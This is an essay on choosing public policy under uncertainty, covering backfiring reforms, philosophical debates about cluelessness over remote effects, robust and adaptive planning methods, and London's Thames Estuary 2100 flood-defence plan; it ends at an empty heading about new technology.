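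In Sierra Leone, the harm may have far exceeded any benefit the reformers could have hoped for. President Joseph Momoh had kept his allies loyal with jobs and contracts. When reforms demanded by foreign lenders reduced what he could give away, he sent the army to take over the diamond fields, and the resentment helped fuel a ten-year civil war. If we raise h from 100 to 300 in the earlier example, a policy with a 20% chance of backfire has an expected gain of 2 instead of 6 and is no longer worth its cost.

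These cases are a serious objection to the naive approach, but they don't support the view that policy makes no difference. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about Ghana's devaluation, it mattered a great deal. The cases also don't support the view that effects are too irregular for governments to aim policy at a goal. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that "systematic forces" sometimes turn good economics into bad politics. They say where to look for these forces, advising governments to be most careful with reforms that enrich already powerful groups or weaken the groups that keep them in check. Both sides could use this advice to estimate q.

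It is unclear how large q usually is. Acemoglu and Robinson describe their examples as mainly illustrative, and we can't infer from a list of failed reforms how many succeeded. Ghana was heading for a crisis even before the devaluation, so Busia might have lost power anyway. The cases give a government reason to ask who will gain power from a reform, but not to expect most reforms to backfire.

Sometimes a government can test a policy before committing to it. The policy with a 40% chance of backfiring wasn't worth adopting outright, but suppose a trial costing 1 would reveal whether it works, backfires or does nothing. There is a 6% chance that it works, in which case the government adopts it and gains 95 after the policy's costs. The expected gain is 0.06 × 95 − 1 = 4.7, so the trial is worth running. But a small trial may not reveal a political backlash, because elites who tolerate an experiment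 in a few villages may oppose the same policy across a whole country.

### Acting on an assumption without believing it

In *The Tyranny of Political Economy*, a column for Project Syndicate, the economist Dani Rodrik worried that his own field was making his advice pointless. He described how economists had come to explain politicians' behaviour by the vested interests behind them. If those interests determine what politicians do, advice can't change it. "The more complete our social science, the more irrelevant our policy analysis," he wrote. A writer for the political science blog Duck of Minerva quoted this and asked where exactly the paradox was.

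It is a fair question, because an economist's wish to be useful is no evidence that anyone will listen. Banerjee and Duflo's appeal to what is safer likewise gives people a reason to act as if policy matters, but no reason to believe that it does. Rodrik (2014) offers a separate argument for believing it in *When Ideas Trump Interests*. He points out that what elites do depends on which strategies they think are available as well as on their interests, so a new idea about policy can change what happens even if nobody gains or loses power.

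Philosophers use the term "acceptance" for relying on a proposition without necessarily believing it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one situation and not in another. For example, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she defends him in court, even if she thinks he is guilty. The assumption guides how she prepares the case, so she is doing more than pretending.

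Acceptance is useful in policy because people can't reopen every question at every step. Once a government has decided that a school programme is worth trying, the officials who hire teachers and order books have to take for granted that the schools will teach children something. They can do this even if they think the programme will probably fail. But when the government is deciding whether to start the programme, it should use its real estimate of the odds.

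Keeping acceptance separate from belief takes effort. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, compares acceptance to hiding an emotion. Someone who keeps a straight face while eating a friend's terrible cooking still feels disgust, but stops it from having its usual effects. Similarly, someone who accepts a proposition has to notice each time her real belief would influence her reasoning, and block it. This is fairly easy for an afternoon but much harder over years. Soter adds that long-term acceptance may change what people believe, because it affects which evidence they look for and how they judge it.

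An experiment with competitive debaters suggests that this can happen quickly. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that randomly assigned experienced debaters to one side of a topic. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side, and even when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

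Ministers and officials often spend years defending a policy, so they may be at least as vulnerable, although their work differs from a debate in many ways. Suppose an official correctly believes that a policy has a 40% chance of backfiring, but after defending it for a while comes to think the chance is 20%. In the earlier example, she will now expect a gain of 1 after costs from each new attempt, when she should expect a loss of 3. In a 2021 lecture, Banerjee said that we should keep taking practical action, but "with humility". One way to do this is to let the people who run a programme assume that it works, and have somebody else decide whether it does.

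## Can we ignore the effects we cannot foresee?

People who evaluate a policy usually count the benefits and harms they can foresee and assume that the rest cancel out. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that this assumption is unjustified. He was criticizing consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but his argument also applies to anyone who chooses policies for their results.

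Lenman imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If we judge acts by all their consequences, sparing her looks like a disaster, but we can't be sure, because a world without Hitler might have produced somebody worse.

The bandit's case is unusual only because we know about Hitler. Suppose somebody stops to help an old woman across the road. Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* that this delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. A delay that short before a couple conceives a child will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. Everything that child later does is partly a result of helping the old woman, and the number of people affected grows with each generation, just as the differences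 made by the butterfly's wingbeat keep growing.

Cowen points out in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that Lenman's argument requires only that a few people matter to the course of history, as long as small acts affect whether they are born. Jones and Olken's evidence about the deaths of autocrats suggests that a few people do matter, which counts against the objection that deeper forces decide the course of history and it makes little difference who is born. So we seem to be clueless, meaning that we have no idea whether an act's total effects are better or worse than those of its alternative.

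### Cancelling in fact and in expectation

The good and bad remote effects of a policy probably don't cancel out. Suppose a policy has 10,000 independent remote effects, each equally likely to save or cost one life. About half will be good and half bad, but the total will be about 80 lives away from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800 away. Greaves uses this property of random sums to argue that remote effects will usually swamp the foreseeable ones. If the policy also saves 10 lives for certain, the chance that it does more good than harm is only about 54% with 10,000 remote effects, and barely above 50% with a million.

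The standard reply is that remote effects cancel in expectation, even if they don't cancel in fact. Suppose a policy saves 10 lives for certain and has a remote effect that is equally likely to save or cost a million. Its expected effect is

10 + ½(1,000,000) − ½(1,000,000) = 10.

The policy will either save 1,000,010 lives overall or lose 999,990, and the 10 lives won't affect which. But if a government doesn't know which will happen, the remote effect gives it no reason for or against the policy, so the 10 lives are still a reason to adopt it.

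The reply depends on the two remote outcomes being exactly equally likely. If the chance of a good remote effect were 49.9995% instead of 50%, the expected effect of the policy would be zero. Anyone who makes the reply therefore needs a reason to treat the odds as even, and not knowing which outcome is likelier isn't enough.

Greaves offers such a reason. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which walking past her leads to one. We know nothing that favours one story over the other, so we should give them equal probability.

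There is another reason to judge acts by their expected effects. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is any fact about what would have followed from an act nobody performed. If you had gone to the pub instead of helping the old woman, you might have walked in a millisecond earlier or later, and different people might have been born as a result. If Hájek is right, even somebody who knew every fact couldn't always say which act would have had better results, but we could still compare the probabilities of each act's possible results.

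### Lenman's doubts about the reply

Lenman objects that the reply relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a quarter if you divide them into red, blue, green and yellow.

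Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true. If you know only that somebody is about to toss a coin, any probability of heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often make a similar assumption before they look at the data. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, thinks we can't defend the principle independently, but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. Greaves's point about matching stories seems enough in the old woman's case, because the two sets of stories divide up the possibilities in the same way.

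Even if the remote effects cancel in expectation, Lenman thinks the foreseeable ones give us only a very weak reason to act. He imagines Allied commanders choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. It seems absurd to choose a beach for the dog's sake when so many lives depend on the choice.

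In a reply to Lenman also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that the dog's leg matters as much as it would on any other day. Larger stakes elsewhere make the reason to avoid breaking it small by comparison, but do not weaken that reason. This seems right, and the example is persuasive mainly because a broken leg is such a small harm. If landing at the first beach would also kill a hundred villagers, few people would think the commanders should ignore those deaths.

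Lenman also calls it "a sophistry" to treat an expected effect of zero the same way whether it comes from total ignorance or from knowing that nothing important will happen. The two cases do differ, but mostly in the value of learning more. A government that could find out the remote effect of the policy that saves 10 lives would adopt it only if that effect was good, which would raise the expected gain from 10 lives to 500,005. If the government has no way to find out, it should make the same choice as if it knew that the policy would have no important remote effect.

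Lenman concludes that we should reject consequentialism and ordinarily leave consequences we can't foresee out of our moral thinking. That wouldn't help a government much, because most moral theories give some weight to consequences, and a finance ministry can hardly choose a tax without considering its effects.

### Simple and complex cases

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's simple. She thinks Lenman's argument fails in those cases, but that cluelessness is a real problem in others, which she calls complex. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think that one option will tend to have much better remote effects, other reasons to think that the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

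Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Many of them give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save, but saving children also affects future population size. The population may grow because more children survive, or parents may have fewer children because they expect them to live. Mogensen (2019) reviews the research in *Maximal cluelessness* and finds studies supporting each possibility.

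Even if we knew the effect on population, we wouldn't know whether it was good. A larger population may strain resources and destroy wildlife, but it may also produce more inventors. These arguments rest on different evidence, unlike the mirror-image stories about the dictator, so it would be a strange coincidence if they balanced exactly.

Suppose a health programme saves 10 lives for certain. If the optimists about population are right, its expected remote effect is a gain of 290 lives. If the pessimists are right, it is a loss of 210. Let w be the probability that the optimists are right. The programme's expected value is then

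10 + 290w − 210(1 − w) = −200 + 500w.

This is positive if w is above 0.4. If the evidence rules out no value of w, the expected value could lie anywhere from −200 to +300, and being sure about the 10 lives helps us very little. But uncertainty about w doesn't always leave us clueless. If the evidence showed that w was between 0.5 and 0.9, the expected value would lie between 50 and 250, so the programme would be worth adopting even though we couldn't give a single expected value.

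### Choosing without a single probability

We could still insist on a precise probability. A minister has to decide, and settling on a number at least makes her assumptions explicit and her choices consistent. Greaves thinks this view may be correct. If it is, complex cases are harder to judge but don't raise a different kind of problem.

But it is hard to say what w should be. With no reason to favour the optimists or the pessimists, a minister might set w at one half, which gives the programme an expected value of 50. Her colleague might notice that the pessimists make two separate claims, one about resources and one about political instability, and give each of the three possibilities a weight of one third. Then w is one third and the expected value is about −33. Both have applied the principle of indifference, but the minister would adopt the programme and her colleague would reject it.

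Philosophers who think the evidence doesn't justify any single number represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probabilities. They need a rule for choosing when one option is better under some probabilities in the set and another is better under others. The table compares how four such rules discussed by Greaves and Mogensen apply to the health programme, assuming that w could be anything from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing has a value of zero.

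| Rule | When an option is acceptable | Verdict on the health programme |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No alternative is better on every probability in the set | Adopting it and doing nothing are both acceptable |
| Restrictive rule | No alternative is better on any probability in the set | Neither is acceptable |
| Supervaluational rule | As under maximality, but only if the option is also best on some probability and all the probabilities agree | It is indeterminate which is acceptable |
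| Maxmin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as any alternative's | Do nothing |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why complex cases feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. Maxmin does, but people who follow it must act as if the most pessimistic estimate for each option were correct, and Mogensen thinks rationality could not require that much pessimism. Maxmin's result also depends on giving inaction a fixed value of zero. If we gave the programme the fixed value of zero instead, doing nothing would be worth anything from −300 to +200, and under maxmin we should adopt the programme.

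Mogensen thinks maximality is plausible enough that we can't rule it out. He applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bed nets could save a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spent about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child. The nets seem far better, but their remote effects could be much larger than their immediate ones. If the evidence allows probabilities on which the nets do less good overall, maximality permits even a donor who wants only to do the most good to give to either charity.

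He admits that he can't prove that reasonable probabilities are so widely spread, and he is inclined to believe that the nets are better. But he knows of no convincing decision theory that supports this belief without understating how little we know.

Maximality also has the flaw that it can let you pass up a certain gain. In an example Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, somebody offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if you have very little idea whether the claim is true, maximality lets you refuse each bet in turn. A government could make the same mistake if it separately judged two policies whose uncertain effects offset each other.

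Cowen thinks that a large enough immediate benefit should outweigh our uncertainty. Nobody would hesitate to stop a terrorist from setting off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan because the distant effects are unknown. If the health programme saved 250 lives instead of 10 and its remote effects stayed the same, its expected value would lie between 40 and 540, so it would be worth adopting whatever the value of w. But if it saved more lives by reaching 25 times as many children, its effects on population would probably grow too. The range would then be −5,000 to +7,500, and we still would not know whether to adopt the programme.

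### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Many people feel that if the effects on population are so obscure, we should ignore them and save the child. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory. They call it bracketing because it sets aside the effects we are clueless about. A policy's effects in 500 years would count as much as its immediate effects if we could foresee them.

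They illustrate it with the choice between the two charities. In a slightly altered version of their example, the nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, and somewhere between 10% and 80% if the donor pays for the nets. The expected value for future generations is then 5 with the wish and between −70 and 35 with the nets, so we can't say which is better for them. We can't say which is better overall either, because the expected total is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 45 for the nets. If we bracket the effects on future generations, we compare only 10 with 1, which favours the nets.

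Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing looks at each beneficiary separately, sets aside everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom we can say which option is better overall. The two versions agree about the nets but disagree in some other cases.

Suppose a reservoir would make one town gain 10 and another lose 5, but which one gains depends on a shift in rainfall that nobody can put odds on. A third town would lose 1 either way, so the three together would gain 4. Under bottom-up bracketing, we ignore the first two towns because we don't know whether either should expect to gain, and we reject the reservoir because the third would lose. If we counted the first two as a single region, we would approve it. Under top-down bracketing, we approve it in both cases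 because the total gain is certain. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this kind of reason, though Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends the bottom-up version as a theory centred on persons.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose a government is choosing among three policies that each affect three towns. "Unknown" means that the expected effect could be anything from −10 to 10.

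| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | Unknown | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Policy C | Unknown | 0 | 1 |

To compare A with B, we have to set aside the second and third towns, and A ranks above B because of the first. B ranks above C because of the second town, and C ranks above A because of the third. A government that followed these rankings one at a time might pay a little to replace C with B, then B with A, then A with C, and end up back at C with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version of bracketing that evaluates whole sequences of choices would avoid this. That may prevent the waste, but it doesn't identify the best of the three.

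It can also be hard to say who the beneficiaries are, since most policies change who will be born. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the future into regions of space and time instead of into people. But how we divide the future can change the verdict, at least in the bottom-up version, as the reservoir example shows.

### Which policies are simple?

A policy resembles the simple case if its main benefits are foreseeable and its remote effects come mostly from changes in who meets whom, and when. Repairing a bridge before it collapses is an example. The repair will change the timing of thousands of journeys, but so would leaving the bridge alone, and nothing suggests that either choice will have worse remote effects than the other. Food inspections and speed limits are similar, and governments can reasonably judge them by the effects they can measure.

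The line is not sharp, because a speed limit also saves lives and so raises some of the same questions about population as malaria nets do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. Greaves finds complex cases everywhere, including whether to go to war, raise taxes to pay for schools, or even give up caffeine. Most people make such choices without much distress, and she suspects that either the distress over charities is excessive or her account of it is incomplete.

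Governments may need rules of thumb, such as judging road-safety measures by deaths and injuries over the next twenty years. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that it can be rational to use such simple procedures even though these ignore what may matter most. A rule of thumb is easier to defend when the effects it measures are the reason for the policy.

Long-range plans are harder to defend in this way because their remote effects are usually their whole purpose. Suppose a government wants to speed up scientific research for the next fifty years so that later generations will be richer. Wealth may help them survive disasters, but faster research may also lead to dangerous inventions sooner. Both arguments are serious, and they are not symmetrical, so the government cannot assume the two effects cancel out. If it leaves out the effects it cannot judge,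 it may have nothing left to count except the cost of the research and a few early discoveries.

Such plans are also hard to learn from. A transport ministry can count crashes after a year and change the speed limit, but nobody alive today will see whether a plan for the year 2300 worked. Mogensen therefore doubts that efforts to improve the very long-run future are exempt from his argument. Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours policies with nearer benefits.

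Plans to prevent catastrophes may be an exception. Cowen points out that stopping the bomb in Manhattan would also avoid later attacks and panics, and that we have no comparable reason to expect the explosion to do good in the long run. So the foreseeable effects and most of what we can say about the remote ones are reasons to stop it. But a government with good reason to prevent a catastrophe still has to choose how. Building more nuclear weapons might deter an attack or start an arms race, so a government could be sure that a nuclear war would be terrible and still be clueless about whether more weapons would make one less likely.

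## What kind of plan works when forecasts fail?

A government that can't tell which policy will turn out best can still choose policies that are easy to correct. Karl Popper recommended this in the 1940s. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who tries to build an ideal society from a blueprint, with the "piecemeal social engineer", who changes one institution at a time to reduce the most urgent evils.

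Kaminer (2024), in *The subjugation to contingency*, quotes Popper's view that reformers rarely carry out even a small plan without changing it a great deal, because they learn as they go and have to compromise. A blueprint for a whole society also takes so long that people's aims may change on the way, and the steps they have already taken may then lead away from what they now want. It requires a few people to hold great power, which Popper thought would probably lead to dictatorship.

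The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in a 1959 article on "muddling through". He was largely describing what officials already did, whereas Popper was telling governments what to do. Officials compared a few policies that differed slightly from the current one, chose one that enough people could accept, and tried again when it disappointed them. They seldom listed all their goals and compared every way of reaching them, because nobody has the time or knowledge to do that.

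A simple example shows why this can work without much foresight. Suppose a reform is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 10 units of harm, and nobody can tell which in advance. If the government has to keep the reform for ten years, its expected value is zero. If the government can measure the effect after one year and drop a harmful reform, the expected value is

½(100) − ½(10) = 45.

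Small steps work only if the harm shows up early and stops when the reform does. Ghana's prime minister lost office after the 1971 devaluation, and he did not regain it when the army reversed the devaluation. Small steps can also lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen, as when railway companies copied one another's gauges. Kaminer notes that by 1979 even Lindblom was hesitantly calling for some utopian thinking.

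### Did distrust of plans weaken city planning?

Kaminer, an architectural theorist at Cardiff University, thinks planners went much too far in rejecting blueprints. In the 1950s and 1960s, city planners drew masterplans that showed what would go where. In many rich countries they now mostly write rules and loose frameworks. British councils publish Local Plans to guide developers, who commission the masterplans. Kaminer argues that governments used to decide in advance how land would meet society's needs, but now they leave this to the market and officials judge the results afterwards.

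He partly blames the idea of contingency. He accepts that general theories often overlook local circumstances, but some writers then treated the world as nothing but local circumstances, which makes any attempt to shape the future look foolish. *Collage City*, a 1978 book by Colin Rowe and Fred Koetter, used Popper's arguments against modern planning and proposed adding to cities in fragments. The 1969 article "Non-Plan" suggested that abolishing planning would make people freer. More recently, the planning theorist Stefano Moroni has argued that governments should set general rules and leave detailed plans to landowners.

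Kaminer concedes that these ideas did not directly cause the decline of planning. Governments facing inflation, unemployment and falling profits turned to free-market economics, and he thinks the idea of contingency helped make the change seem legitimate.

Even this weaker claim is hard to confirm, because his evidence is mostly what theorists wrote. The dates fit only in part. The attacks of the 1960s came shortly before the retreat from planning, but Popper's came in the 1940s, and masterplanning flourished for another twenty years. Kaminer himself says Local Plans were only general guides when they began after a 1947 law, so the critics of the 1960s can't have made them loose. He also says that planning weakened in most of the countries he has in mind, as we would expect if they shared the same economic troubles. A better test would compare countries where the critics were influential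 with similar countries where they weren't.

His argument about who bears the uncertainty is stronger. An unpredictable city may excite a well-paid professional, but it makes someone with an insecure job and home anxious. And if a council refuses to decide where housing should go, developers will decide instead. This is a good objection to replacing plans with rules, but it isn't much of an argument for blueprints, since a government can settle some things in advance and leave others until it knows more.

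### How much prediction does preparation need?

Even reversible reforms require some prediction. A government that keeps one after a good year is predicting that the next nine years will be similar. This supports Bostrom's reply to Crow and Sarewitz, who called predictability irrelevant and recommended learning and adapting instead.

The two sides seem to disagree less than their wording suggests. Crow and Sarewitz said that preparation does not require "accurate prediction", and Bostrom's reply shows only that it requires some prediction. He treats predictability as a matter of degree, so being able to rule out even one scenario is of some use. A city that knows the sea will rise, but not how fast, still has a reason to reserve land for a flood wall.

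Bostrom agrees that it is often a good idea to keep plans flexible and to choose policies that suit many possible futures. But he thinks this is only part of the answer, because there may be traps we can avoid only by seeing them well in advance. Crow and Sarewitz's methods would be enough if we always had time to react after noticing a danger.

### Choosing a policy for many futures

Analysts usually predict the future as well as they can and then look for the policy that suits the prediction. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed robust decision-making for cases where nobody knows the odds or people can't agree on them. They look for actions today that would serve our long-term interests across a wide range of futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert still warns that the search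 for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, the policies open to them and the things they are unsure about. Analysts build a computer model that connects these.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Each set of assumptions is one possible future, and they don't yet say how likely it is.
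3. They look for what a policy's failures have in common. A new reservoir might fail mainly in futures where the population grows by more than a fifth and rainfall drops by more than a tenth.
4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, perhaps by adding a pipeline that the city will build only if both things start to happen, and test it again.
5. The decision-makers compare what each surviving policy gains in some futures with what it gives up in others. Only then do they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change their choice.

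The fifth step often uses regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the best result any of the policies would have achieved there, minus its own result. Suppose a city expects its population to grow quickly. It could build a whole rail network now (the blueprint), build one line and reserve land for the others (the robust policy), or wait. In the first future the city grows as expected, in the second it grows slowly, and in the third it shrinks.

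| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Decline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 100 | 20 | −40 | 75 |
| Robust policy | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Wait | 40 | 45 | 35 | 60 |

The blueprint is by far the best policy if the forecast is right. If the city shrinks, the blueprint yields −40 and waiting yields 35, so the blueprint's regret is 75. The robust policy is best only if growth is slow, but its result is never more than 40 below the best one.

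A city that knew the odds could simply choose the policy with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability of fast growth, and suppose that slow growth and decline are equally likely. The expected values are then

Blueprint: 100p + (20 − 40)(1 − p)/2 = 110p − 10

Robust policy: 60p + (50 + 30)(1 − p)/2 = 20p + 40.

The blueprint has a higher expected value than the robust policy only if p, the chance of fast growth, is above 5/9, or about 56%. Two planners who put that chance at 20% and 50% can therefore agree on the robust policy without resolving their disagreement. A planner who is sure the chance is 80% should build the network. Waiting has an expected value of 40 whatever p is, so on these assumptions the robust policy beats it whenever p is above zero.

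Choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest can give odd results, because regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a reckless scheme that would give 200 with fast growth and −100 otherwise. Its largest regret is 150, so the city rejects it. But the scheme raises the best possible result under fast growth to 200, so the largest regrets become 100 for the blueprint, 140 for the robust policy and 160 for waiting. The city would now switch to the blueprint because of a scheme it has rejected. Regret is more useful for showing where a policy is weak than as a rule for choosing one.

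### Deciding in advance when to change course

A policy can do well in many futures by changing as the future becomes clearer. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which makes sure emissions fall but limits the cost. A government might, for instance, sell extra permits to pollute once their price passes a ceiling it announced beforehand.

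In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning whole sequences of such changes. The textbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents it alongside robust decision-making. Planners first work out when the current policy will stop meeting its goals. A flood wall, for example, might be good enough until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. They do the same for each policy that could replace it, and draw the results like a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends where that policy stops working, and the stations are places to switch to another line. Some first steps lead to a dead end, so the planners choose one that leaves good routes open. They also decide which measurements will trigger a switch.

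They have to change before the old policy fails, because a new one takes time to put in place:

level at which to start = level at which the policy fails − (rate of change × time needed).

Suppose the flood wall protects the city until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and its replacement takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work has to start when it has risen by 30 centimetres. At 1.5 centimetres a year, work has to start at 15 centimetres, and at 2 centimetres a year it has to start immediately. If the replacement took only two years to build, the city could wait until the sea had risen by 56 centimetres, even at the fastest rate. Adaptive planning therefore still needs forecasts, but they only have to cover the time it takes to make the next change. This is a great help with a speed limit, which can be changed quickly, but less help with a flood barrier.

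### The Thames Estuary

London's flood defences are the best-known case of this kind of planning. They protect about 1.4 million people with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine large barriers and gates, the most important of which is the Thames Barrier at Woolwich. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes the barrier when it expects water to come over those walls. It has to do this more often as the sea rises, and more than about 50 closures a year would leave too little time for maintenance.

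The agency and its partners began carrying out the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) calls it the first British flood strategy centred on adapting to climate change. The thresholds in the table come from Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the dates from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An extreme tide here means a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and heights are in metres above the standard British reference level.

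| Change | Threshold in the 2012 plan | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | An extreme tide at Southend would exceed 5.24 m | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | The barrier closes more than 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier | An extreme tide at the barrier would exceed 6.5 m | 2070 |

The agency has fixed how high the walls must be at each stage. If the sea rises faster than it expects, it will keep the heights and bring the deadlines forward. Planners in 2012 therefore didn't need to know the water level in a particular year, as long as they could see each threshold coming in time to act.

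The agency has seven options for the barrier. It could upgrade the present one, with or without marshes nearby to store flood water, or fit it with locks and a second set of gates. The other four options are to build a new barrier at one of two sites further downstream, with or without the locks and extra gates. The agency will choose by 2040, but whichever option it picks, it expects to need a barrier with locks and two sets of gates by 2120, because by then the gates will have to shut out many ordinary high tides. Like Bostrom's traveller, London's defences are in one respect easier to predict further ahead, though the date when London will need that barrier still depends on how fast the sea rises.

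According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check for signs of change every five years and update the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten. They monitor the sea, the condition of the walls, and the number of people and homes at risk. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040. Two of the options had looked better than the rest in 2012, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of the options were much closer, so the agency kept them all open.

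Under a blueprint fixed in 2012, London might have raised the walls fifteen years too late and committed itself to a barrier that no longer looks clearly better than the others. The agency needed more than observations of the river to find this out. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes the model that led to the earlier date for the walls. It simulates many possible combinations of future sea level, tides, storms and river flow to estimate how often the barrier will close in later years. This fits Bostrom's side of the argument better than Crow and Sarewitz's, since the planners changed course because of a forecast.

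The plan may already be running late. In August 2026, the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, and the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than expected (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). The officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. At that pace, work would have to start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and should have started in 2020 to finish by 2050. The agency told the newspaper that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

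If these officials are right, a government that had picked a reasonable design in 2012 and started building would be better off now, even if the design wasn't the best one. The plan has still done better than a fixed timetable would have, because its mistakes keep coming to light, though it is less clear whether they do so soon enough. London has been slow to act before. Work on the present barrier began in 1974, 21 years after the 1953 flood that created the demand for it.

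The plan also keeps the design of a new barrier open without leaving the riverside to developers, so Kaminer's complaint that flexible planning hands decisions to the market does not fit it well. The agency needs to secure land for the barrier by 2050, in an area where demand for land is very high, and it has warned against ground-floor homes near the existing one. Kaminer's criticism of "resilience", which he thinks shifts responsibility from governments to individuals, applies better to the marshes of the outer estuary. There the agency will keep the defences at their present level and let the risk of flooding grow, while helping communities to prepare. This is defensible, since higher walls would protect very few properties, but it leaves the people who live there with the growing risk.

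### The price of keeping options open

Until the agency chooses a barrier, it needs rights to land for every option. It is looking at an area of 4 square kilometres at one possible site and 7 at another, though it will need only part of either. Suppose keeping a second site available until 2040 costs £100 million, and building there would save £1 billion if it proved to be the better site. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the chance that it proves better is above 10%. The agency says four of its options are about equally good. If it expects that to remain true, it might as well choose one now and release the rest of the land, but if new evidence could show that one is better, it has a reason to wait.

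A report by the engineering institution IET put the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion and described a gap in its funding. A government can use a threshold to decide when to act, but reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee that the money will be available.

Robust policies also have a weakness, because analysts can test them only against futures that somebody has thought of. Suppose the city with the railway has overlooked a fourth future, in which driverless taxis make a single rail line a burden. The blueprint would give 0 there, the robust policy −60 and waiting 20. The largest regret is then 75 for the blueprint, 80 for the robust policy and 60 for waiting, so the policy that looked safest is now the worst of the three. Running the model ten thousand times would not have revealed this if every run left out the taxis.

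The Thames plan is less exposed to this problem than most. The main danger is a rising sea, which changes slowly in one direction and is easy to measure. The agency can also look up how often the barrier closed last year. A government that tried to set similar thresholds for a political crisis, or for a new technology, would have to guess which measurements mattered, and might get no warning.

Some goals also need a reliable commitment. A half-built flood barrier doesn't keep water out, and firms may refuse to invest in anything that depends on a policy the government might drop. Suppose a clean steelworks costs £100 million and will earn £150 million if a carbon tax stays in place, but only £30 million if it doesn't. A firm that cares only about expected profit will build it if it thinks the tax has more than about a 58% chance of surviving. If the government promises to keep an open mind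 about the tax, it may push the firm's estimate below 58%, and then conclude from the lack of new steelworks that the tax doesn't work.

A government can make its policy easier to predict by stating in advance the conditions for changing it. If it says that it will cut the tax only when the price of steel passes a certain level, the firm has to forecast the price of steel rather than the decisions of every future minister. But the government then has to keep the tax while the price is below that level, even if it later learns something that makes it wish it had chosen differently.

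## When should policy act on a new technology?

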